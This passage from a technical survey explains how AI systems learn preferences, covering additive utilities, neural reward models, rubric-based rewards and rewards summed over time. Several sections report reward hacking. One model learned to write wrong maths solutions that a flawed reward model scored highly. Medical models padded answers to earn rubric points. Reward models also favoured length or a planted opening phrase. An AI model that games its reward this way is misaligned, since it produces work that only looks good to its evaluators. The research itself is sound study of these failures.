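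Random errors in a person's answers make prediction harder in the worst case. If all the recorded pairs are nearly tied, the answers are almost random. But errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model make it possible to recover the weights. With $m$ features and $n$ comparisons, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

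This guarantee requires the recorded pairs to vary in every direction that the weights can. No set of pairs can do this with the eight trip features, because moving value from one table to the other changes no comparison. The assistant first has to remove the redundant features using the canonical decomposition, which leaves five.

Ge and colleagues show that a learner that can choose its questions can recover the weights even from error-free answers. The number of questions grows as $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The method finds each weight in turn by binary search, and it assumes that the learner can construct two options with any desired difference in features. No two trips differ by three tenths of a night train, but two lotteries over trips can, because a 30% chance of a night train counts as 0.3 of that feature. The bound questions use lotteries,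 so they can narrow down a number where comparisons between trips cannot.

### Learning the factors

So far the assistant has known which attributes belong together. In *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012) learn the grouping from comparisons too, provided no factor has more than $k$ attributes. They give every group of up to $k$ attributes a table of unknown numbers. Each comparison then becomes a linear inequality requiring the preferred outcome's numbers to add up to more than the other outcome's. Linear programming finds numbers that satisfy all the inequalities, if any exist.

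For a fixed $k$, the number of comparisons needed to predict new ones well grows only polynomially with the number of attributes. But the number of unknowns grows quickly with $k$. For 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 800 unknowns if $k$ is 2, 9,920 if it is 3, and 583,568 if it is 5, the size of the largest factors in the car-rental problem. The full table of outcomes has only about twice as many entries.

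It therefore makes sense to start with $k = 1$ and raise it only when necessary. The traveller needs to give only two answers to rule out $k = 1$: that night is better on a train, and that day is better on a plane.

This test is less clear with real answers. If no solution exists, Bigot and colleagues suggest allowing each inequality to fail by some amount and minimizing the total. But a mistake in one of the two answers would also explain the conflict, and the program can't be used to distinguish a mistake from an interaction without more data.

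Comparisons may also fail to identify the factors even when every answer is correct. Bigot and colleagues give a ranking over four attributes that can be produced by two quite different sets of factors, neither of which can be simplified. One set has three factors, each pairing the first attribute with one of the remaining three. The other set has one factor for the first two attributes and one for the last three.

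Either set works for choosing among outcomes that are certain, but the difference between them can matter for gambles. The person in Bacchus and Grove's example ranks the four combinations of health and wealth in the same order as an additive utility would. A program that fits the simplest utility to this ranking will therefore find no interaction between health and wealth, and will misjudge the person's preferences between gambles.

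Herin and colleagues set no limit on the size of the factors. Their method starts with a separate function for every possible group of attributes and adds a penalty that pushes the weights of most groups to zero. The remaining groups are the factors. However, the method learns from overall ratings, which people may find harder to give than comparisons. The number of groups also roughly doubles with each added attribute, from 127 for seven attributes to more than a million for 20.

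### When the factors are wrong

If the assumed factors are too small, more data will not correct the utility. Suppose the assistant uses least squares to fit an additive utility to accurate ratings of all eight trips. The traveller's ratings average 5 for both night and day trips, so the fitted utility treats night and day as equally good. It therefore gives a bed on the night train the same value as a bed on the day train, although the traveller prefers the night-train bed by 4 points. The errors are at least visible here, because the fitted utility contradicts many of the ratings.

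Answers to direct questions can fail to reveal that the assumed factors are wrong. Imagine a traveller who gives the same answers to the four lottery questions as ours, but finds beds on trains too cramped and would rather have a seat. All four questions concern trips with a seat or flights with a bed, so none of the answers conflicts with the assumed factors. The assistant adds the 2 points for a bed on a night flight to the 8 for a night train with a seat, and books a bed on the night train. A question about a bed on a train would have exposed the error, but under the assumed factors its answer was already known, so an assistant that chooses questions by expected value of information or minimax regret would never ask it.

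## What does a neural reward model represent, and how much feedback does it need?

Someone who sets up a GAI utility has to decide which attributes interact, and a wrong decision can go unnoticed, as with the traveller who dislikes beds on trains. A neural reward model doesn't require anyone to list or group the attributes. It takes a description of an outcome and produces a number, and training on people's comparisons determines which features of the description affect that number.

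### From a description to a number

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard design for language. Take the traveller's request as the prompt $x$ and "a night train with a bed" as a possible response $y$. The model calculates the reward in two steps:

1. A pretrained language model, called the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a vector $h = f(x, y)$, typically a few thousand numbers long.
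2. A small head, usually a single linear layer, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, so that $r(x, y) = w \cdot h$.

The second step has the same form as the GAI utility $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A person chose the eight trip features in $\phi$, but a neural reward model usually learns its features from the data, because training adjusts the backbone as well as the weights.

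For each comparison, training calculates the reward of the preferred response $y_w$ and of the rejected response $y_l$, and then the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Minimizing this loss means finding the rewards under which the Bradley-Terry model makes people's actual choices most likely. If the preferred trip scores 0.5 higher than the other, the predicted chance of the choice is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If it scores 0.5 lower, the chance is 38% and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the first reward relative to the second, and makes a larger change when the prediction was further off.

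The method goes back to Christiano and colleagues, whose networks scored video frames and robot movements without a pretrained language model. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however different the two options are. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never exceeds 95%.

OpenAI later used the method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A labeller ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking at once extracts more information from the same feedback.

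Developers have since added other sources of reward. AI models can make comparisons in place of people, and automatic checks can reward correct answers in mathematics or programming. Some reward models score each step of an answer, or add up scores on separate criteria. But Li, Fu and Guo (2026) say in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* that most training on human preferences still relies on a single number from the reward model. In several newer training methods, the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

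### What a network can express

A large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, so a reward model can in principle represent any interaction between attributes. For example, it can represent a traveller who values a bed more on a night flight than on a night train. A GAI utility needs a table of all eight trips to represent the same traveller. However, nobody can read the interactions off the network's weights.

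A reward model still outputs one number per outcome, so it can't treat two outcomes as incomparable or represent circular preferences. Circular preferences matter most when one model has to fit many people.

The final score can also leave out information about preferences that the reward model's vectors contain. Li and colleagues show a reward model giving similar or even reversed scores to two opposite responses, although its vectors for them were clearly different. To test whether the vectors contain useful information about preferences, they moved each response's reward towards the rewards of responses with similar vectors, then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the adjusted rewards. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 42.9%, compared with 36.3% without the adjustment. Shuffling the vectors among the responses gave worse results than making no adjustment.

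### What comparisons leave open

A model that can represent the right rewards may still not learn them, because many different rewards fit the same comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions. So if a trip scores 7 and a restaurant booking for another request scores 5, we can't conclude that the trip is the better response. These arbitrary constants also make it meaningless to take the median or minimum of several models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero.

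*ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, and so provides no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. The same can happen within one prompt. If a traveller compares trains only with trains and flights only with flights, we could add 20 to the reward of every flight without changing how well the model fits the data, but the assistant would then always book a flight.

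One remedy is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and argue that comparisons across prompts can train a better model. These comparisons would connect the separate groups, but people may find it hard to judge between responses to unrelated requests, such as a poem and a train booking.

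Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so developers could replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for the assistant deciding whether to wait for the night train, or for reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average reward over the responses a model might produce.

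Even the frequency of each choice does not determine the rewards if people's attention varies. If people choose the day train over the day flight 75% of the time, the train's reward is 1.1 higher under the Bradley-Terry model. But the difference could be 2.2 if people were half as attentive, or zero if they chose the train out of habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any set of rewards can explain any choice frequencies if habits can differ freely from pair to pair. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind can't show which rewards are right. Developers would need other evidence about how carefully people had chosen.

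### Combinations absent from the data

The trip shows what can happen with missing combinations. Suppose the training data contain no comparisons that involve a night flight, which leaves 15 of the 28 pairs. Two networks could then assign these rewards:

| Trip | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| night train with a bed | 10 | 10 |
| night train with a seat | 8 | 8 |
| day train with a seat | 7 | 7 |
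| day train with a bed | 6 | 6 |
| day flight with a seat | 4 | 4 |
| day flight with a bed | 3 | 3 |
| night flight with a bed | 2 | 7 |
| night flight with a seat | 0 | 5 |

Network A matches the traveller's utilities. In network B, a flight is always worth three points less than a train at the same time of day with the same accommodation, which matches the traveller's utilities for both day flights. The two networks have the same loss on every comparison in the data, and would tie on any new test with the same six trips. But if all the trains are full, an agent using network A books the day flight with a seat, while one using network B books the night flight with a bed, which the traveller values at only 2.

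More comparisons among the six trips would not help. Preferring the simpler explanation would not help either, because network B, in which transport doesn't interact with anything, is the simpler one. A GAI learner with the right factors could at least detect that the data don't determine the value of a night flight, whereas a single network outputs a value with no sign that it is undetermined.

The network's pretraining partly determines what it fills in. A backbone pretrained on many complaints about night flights might lead to network A, and one pretrained on many tips about saving on hotels might lead to network B. A correct guess makes a question unnecessary, but the network may guess this traveller's preferences wrongly.

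Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much such guesses vary. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. On new comparisons of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate. For summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties. However, a response that one model ranked first got significantly lower rewards from models with a different pretraining run, and this gap did not disappear at larger sizes.

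Fine-tuning alone can also produce disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward heads on the same backbone gave substantially different rewards to the same responses, and that constant offsets could not explain the differences.

A reward model's values can depend on its pretraining data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

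To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two had narrowed but not closed after about 77,000 comparisons. Most of it was gone after roughly 100,000, but a gap remained between each model and a third family, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, but because the training data was the same, these differences must come from the backbones. A developer's choice of backbone therefore determines some of the reward model's values.

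### Features learned in place of the intended ones

A network can also fit the data by using the wrong features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the responses labellers prefer tend to be longer, so a network can reduce its loss by rewarding length. The paper also lists biases towards confident statements, agreement with the user, certain positions or opening words, and invented supporting details. It mainly argues that these features are correlated, so if a developer corrects only one, training exploits the others instead.

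*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such biases by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and by calculating the share of a response that repeats the prompt. But a correlation between length and reward does not prove a bias, because a longer answer may be better. In one test in *One Bias After Another* (2026), applying a correction to a reward model already trained to have no length bias raised this correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests for length bias more directly, by making a response much longer without changing its content and checking whether its reward changes.

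Yang and colleagues try to separate quality from such features without listing the features in advance. Their model changes the standard design in four ways:

- An encoder splits the backbone's vector into two smaller ones, one for what should affect the reward and one for everything else.
- The reward head uses only the first vector, and a penalty limits how much information that vector can hold.
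- Another head tries to predict people's choices from the second vector, and training changes the encoder to make this as hard as possible.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original vector from both parts, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

The model predicted 62.3% of choices correctly on dialogue datasets it had not trained on, compared with 59.7% for a standard reward model. In mathematics, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. The model's average reward was also almost constant across solutions of different lengths. The other models in that test tended to penalize long solutions, so length bias can favor short responses as well as long ones.

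The clearest result comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase equally often to both. On familiar kinds of dialogue, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and the new model's by only 1.7.

It isn't obvious why the design should achieve this. The phrase did predict people's choices in the training data, so the third change pushes it out of the second vector, not the one that determines the reward. The limit on information may explain most of the effect, since InfoRM, an earlier model that relies on such a limit, lost only 4.0 points. The result also doesn't show whether labellers actually preferred responses with that opening. If they did, the data would look the same, and ignoring the phrase would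 be a mistake.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, take a different approach. Their reward is a sum over many learned components:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x, y)\, \Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly component $k$ is present in a response, and $\Phi_k$ is the component's overall weight. Neither can be negative, so a flaw can lower the reward only by weakening a good component. Under the model's prior, most of these values are close to zero, and the model learns a probability distribution for each. This resembles an additive utility, but nobody chose the components, and the researchers used GPT-5 to interpret the most heavily weighted ones.

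Duan and colleagues tested length bias on pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.123 for their model and 0.488 for a standard reward model. On these pairs, the standard model chose the better response only 33.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

### How many comparisons developers use

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They taught a robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the same experiment's computing.

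Reward models for language use far more feedback. Eisenstein and colleagues used 44,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected from people to train a helpful assistant. The two datasets in the study by Christian and colleagues contain about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. These totals overstate the human effort where AI models made some of the judgments.

Even these datasets have few comparisons for the number of responses in them. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with each model appearing in more than 26,000. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so 100,000 responses come with 50,000 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of a million comparisons. A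 reward model can be trained with fewer only because responses with similar vectors are assumed to have similar rewards.

### What the guarantees cover

In the simplest case, the backbone is fixed and training changes only a linear head with $d$ weights. With $n$ comparisons, the bound on the error in the weights is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, as it is for the table entries of a GAI utility. With 4,000 weights, $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls to 0.1 after 400,000 comparisons.

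However, Zhu and colleagues' bound measures errors only to the extent that the compared responses differed in the relevant features. If no comparison involved a night flight, the estimated reward for night flights could be far off without violating the bound. They prove that choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can therefore fail, with an expected loss that in some cases stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons there are.

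Their solution is to be pessimistic and reduce the reward of responses that the data cover poorly. If the trains were full, a pessimistic assistant would book the day flight with a seat, because it had no evidence about night flights. This would be right for our traveller but wrong for someone who loves night flights. The guarantee for pessimism therefore requires the data to cover the best choice well enough.

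*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) extends the analysis to reward functions that need not be linear. Suppose the true reward function is one of $N$ candidates, with rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sum of squared errors in the predicted reward differences over all compared pairs is at most $2e\log(N/\delta)$. For a million candidates and 95% confidence, that is about 91, so with 10,000 comparisons the average squared error is at most about 0.009. Doubling the number of candidates adds less than 4 to the total. This explains how a very flexible model can learn from limited data, but the bound again applies only to pairs like those in the data, so Networks A and B would both satisfy it.

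Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for deep networks that includes the error from approximating the true reward. It concerns regret, which here is how much worse the response with the highest learned reward is than the best response, on average. With $n$ comparisons, the regret shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{(d + 2\beta)(3 - 2\alpha)}},$$

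where $d$ is now the number of inputs, $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's preferences are clearer.

This rate can be extremely slow. With ten inputs, $\beta = 1$ and no assumption about clarity ($\alpha = 0$), the exponent is $-1/36$, so halving the bound takes $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, times as many comparisons. If people nearly always have a clear favourite, it takes about 4,000 times as many. But a backbone's vector has thousands of entries, not ten, so even with clear preferences the bound can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. The likely reason is that people's choices depend on far fewer features than the vector contains, and that pretraining has already picked out many of them.

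### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Developers can also try to reduce the number of answers they need from people by choosing informative comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the data, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They called their method a crude approximation and suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of information instead. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explores choosing comparisons with a model that gives each item a separate score and tracks the uncertainty in that score. Because it scores each item separately, the model suits a fixed list of items better than an open-ended range of responses.

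Choosing questions on which the networks disagree would work well for the trip if the assistant had both network A and network B. They disagree about whether the night flight with a bed is better than the day flight with a seat, so the assistant would ask the traveller, whose answer would rule out network B. But if all the assistant's networks resembled network B, they would agree and the assistant would never ask. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run are too similar to expose many of one another's errors, and that some errors occur in all the models regardless of pretraining.

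The timing of people's answers also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people judge new behaviour as it appeared.

Improving the model can reduce the number of answers needed by more than choosing better questions does. Using the first version of a small Gemma model, Duan and colleagues' model predicted 74.2% of held-out choices after training on 40,000 comparisons, while a standard model predicted 72.1% after 400,000. The advantage was smaller with the second version of Gemma, where their model reached 77.2% after 40,000 comparisons and the standard model reached 76.6% after 400,000.

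### How accurate reward models are

Duan and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model scored 93.6% on RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The reward model they started from had scored 93.1%. Accuracy on everyday human judgments is much lower. In the dialogue data that Yang and colleagues used, the best model agreed with people on only 72.3% of comparisons of familiar kinds. The difference is probably partly because people disagree with one another about such responses.

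Surface features can also affect the test scores. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for such features, and the program found several in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted a response's label with a precision of 1.00, so a model could do well on these pairs by recognizing apologies. In another part of the test, the rejected responses were typically long and heavily formatted, so a model that favours length and heavy formatting would score lower there.

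Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how well they work in training. In the mathematics experiments by Yang and colleagues, the standard reward model picked the better solution in 67.9% of familiar comparisons and InfoRM in 66.1%. Before training, the language model solved 66.9% of the problems. It solved 67.8% after training with the standard reward model, but only 48.0% after training with InfoRM, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that InfoRM scored highly.

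## What is assumed when a reward is a sum over criteria or over time?

Developers can avoid relying on a single opaque score by dividing a judgment into parts and adding up the results. They may give points for separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, or a reward for each step an AI agent takes. Either way, they assume that the value of one part doesn't depend on the others, which is the assumption behind an additive utility.

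### Points for separate criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer that meets criteria worth 8 and 3 points but has a fault worth −5 scores 6 out of a possible 20, or 0.3.

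Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rubrics to train language models. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, their reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but starting with about 150 is safer. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the safe dose and 3 for using the patient's data, and deducts 1 for ignoring the risk of the full dose. A response that calculates 780 correctly and then recommends giving all of it would earn 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points from these criteria, while one that recommends the safe dose without any explanation would earn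 5. The calculation has little value if it leads to a dangerous recommendation, but the rubric gives it 5 points either way.

A rubric for the trip has the same problem if it has separate criteria for taking the train, travelling at night and having a bed. Like any additive utility, its total score uses one weight for night travel on both trains and planes, and one weight for a bed both at night and during the day, so neither weight can suit both cases.

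A rubric can represent the trip if some of its criteria cover combinations. These four reproduce all eight of the traveller's utilities:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The trip is by train | 5.5 |
| The traveller has a bed | 0.5 |
| The time suits the transport (night for trains, day for planes) | 2.5 |
| The accommodation suits the time (bed at night, seat by day) | 1.5 |

The day train with a seat, for example, gets 5.5 + 1.5 = 7 points. The last two criteria act as factors in a GAI utility. A rubric of this kind therefore represents only the interactions that someone has written into a criterion. Fishburn's condition applies between criteria, so the expected reward depends on how likely a response is to meet each criterion, but not on how likely it is to meet them together. Gunjal and colleagues describe their rubrics as checklists of independent subgoals, which suggests that combinations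 are easy to leave out.

### Weights that change with the prompt

Some reward models produce a separate score for each of several qualities and then combine them. An early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Fixed weights would be too rigid, because safety matters more for a request about a dangerous topic than for a maths problem. A small network called a gate therefore chooses the weights from the prompt:

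$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x, y)$$

The weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. Each $r'_i$ is one of the scores minus a multiple of the verbosity score, with the multiple chosen so that longer answers don't automatically score higher.

The gate's input is the prompt, not the response. If the traveller says that they have to fly, the gate can give more weight to a score for daytime travel. But if the request leaves the transport open, responses that suggest trains and responses that suggest flights get the same weights, which would again have to favour night travel for trains and daytime travel for flights. Weights that depend only on the prompt therefore don't let one quality of a response change the value of another.

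Attributes can still interact within a score. ArmoRM calculates each score from a vector that describes the whole response, so its helpfulness score could be high for night trains and day flights, and someone reading the 19 scores would not see why. For a fixed prompt, the weighted sum reduces to an ordinary linear head. But no single set of head weights describes ArmoRM across all prompts, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, treats the scores separately.

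ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a standard reward model of the same size. The two models differed in their training data as well as in how they produced the final score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

### One overall judgment

Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving the combination to the judge. They gave a language model the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, which allows the judge to let the value of one criterion depend on another. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward, using rubrics that two different language models had written:

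| Test | Source of the rubrics | Weighted sum | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 |
| Graduate-level science | o3-mini | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4o | 30.3% | 36.6% |

The overall score did better in all four comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed, hand-picked weights can. These results don't establish that interactions between criteria made the difference, because the judge may also have used a weighted sum, with better weights. A single score isn't enough to check this.

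A sum can predict well which of two finished responses people prefer. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared speech samples on five qualities and then overall. An equally weighted sum of their five preferences predicted the majority's overall choice 93.0% of the time for English–Japanese samples and 82.6% for English–Spanish ones. A model that could weight the qualities differently did no better on the English–Japanese samples (92.1%), but this comparison did not test for interactions between qualities.

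Other studies also found that how criteria are combined matters little for evaluation. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the individual judgments fixed, and neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results. In *CriterAlign* (2026), which predicts people's choices between pieces of code, replacing a weighted sum with a final judge raised accuracy only from 49.6% to 50.3%. Comparing the two pieces directly on each criterion helped much more, raising another rubric method's accuracy to 61.8% from a best of 55.0% when the pieces were scored separately.

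However, predicting people's choices is an easier test of a summed reward than training a model on it. Ordinary responses seldom meet every minor criterion while failing the most important one, so a sum that ignores interactions between criteria will usually rank them sensibly. Training moves a model towards whatever combination scores highest, even if it was rare in the responses people judged.

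### What a model learns from a sum

The most direct evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. On HealthBench, coverage, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physicians' criteria that training did not use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

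The paper attributes this to scoring that gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and is much easier to produce. To test this explanation without training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

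They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined them. In one version, a group of related criteria earned points only if the answer met all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria worth one point each. Under a sum, meeting the third always adds one point. Under the grouped version, it adds three points if the answer already meets the other two and nothing otherwise, so its value depends on the others. The results for the medical model were as follows:

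| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last row is the paper's own method, ProRubric. It rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

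This is good evidence that the sum causes some of the loss in appropriateness, since neither new weights nor shorter answers helped much. But the alternatives recovered less than 40% of that loss. The paper attributes the rest to the addition that remains between groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because putting all the criteria into one group, which leaves nothing to add, gave almost the same appropriateness, 36.9. A more likely cause is that few criteria penalize unrequested material. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

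The effect also depends on the subject. With a sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Language models judged all these answers, and the two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's.

### Gates and prerequisites

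If some criteria matter only when others hold, developers can build that into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first adds up the points, then sets the total to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the safe dose were an essential criterion in the bicarbonate example, the response recommending 780 units would score zero. No choice of weights could do this, because the calculation would have to be worth 5 points in one response and 0 in another.

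The evidence on such strict rules is mixed. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), models learned to follow instructions best when they earned a reward only for meeting every criterion. They scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. However, the test also favours meeting every criterion, so the strict reward was closer to what it measured. A strict rule also makes the judge's mistakes matter more, since one wrong verdict can remove the whole reward.

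Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce that risk with a softer rule. They link criteria in a graph, much like the parents and children in a CP-net. A criterion can be a prerequisite for another, as correct facts are for the use of evidence. Or it can activate another, so that a missing medical disclaimer counts as a fault only if the response gives medical advice. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

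$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where the product covers the criteria $j$ on which $i$ depends. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the score that remains if $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for activation. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for correct facts, a strong prerequisite. The first score falls to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.25. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

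A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 66.4 across tests of medicine, writing and law after training with a plain sum, 64.0 with strict gates and 72.6 with the softer rule. On HealthBench, linking criteria at random gave a slightly worse result than the plain sum, so the gain depends on having the right links. Of 5,000 HealthBench rubrics, 92% had at least one link, with an average of 11 links for 11 criteria.

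Lv and colleagues also tried writing the conditions into the criteria and then using a plain sum. This raised the average across two models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the gain from the softer rule, which raised it to 73.3. Writing better criteria can therefore solve much of the problem, as in the four-line rubric for the trip.

The links can weaken a criterion but never reverse it, so a single criterion for travelling at night still couldn't represent the traveller. Two criteria could do it, with one for night that counts only on trains and one for day that counts only on planes. A UCP-net's table for time works this way. The method doesn't cover criteria that can replace each other or that depend on each other in a cycle. It also can't supply a link or criterion that nobody thought of.

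### Adding rewards over time

The second kind of sum appears when an agent acts in steps. At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, a description of its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The resulting sequence is a trajectory, and a rule for choosing actions is a policy. In the standard formulation, the value of a trajectory is its return,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The reward $R$ is called Markov if it depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier.

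Christiano and colleagues scored video clips by adding up the predicted reward at each moment. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most later work on learning from preferences between trajectories also assumes that people tend to prefer the higher total. Standard reward models for language avoid this assumption within a single answer because they score the answer as a whole.

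Suppose a traveller spends two days in a city and wants to visit exactly one museum. They don't mind which day:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| no museum | 0 |
| museum on the first day only | 1 |
| museum on the second day only | 1 |
| museum on both days | 0 |

No pair of daily rewards adds up to these values. Visiting a museum on the first day improves the plan if the second day has no museum and makes it worse if the second day has one. The first day's reward would therefore have to be both higher and lower with a museum than without. Discounting doesn't remove this contradiction, since it only rescales the second day's reward.

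The rewards an assistant learns instead depend on the comparisons it sees. If it fits daily rewards to the four values by least squares, it rates every plan at 0.5. If people only compare one museum visit with none, it learns that museum visits are good, so it books one for each day.

### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

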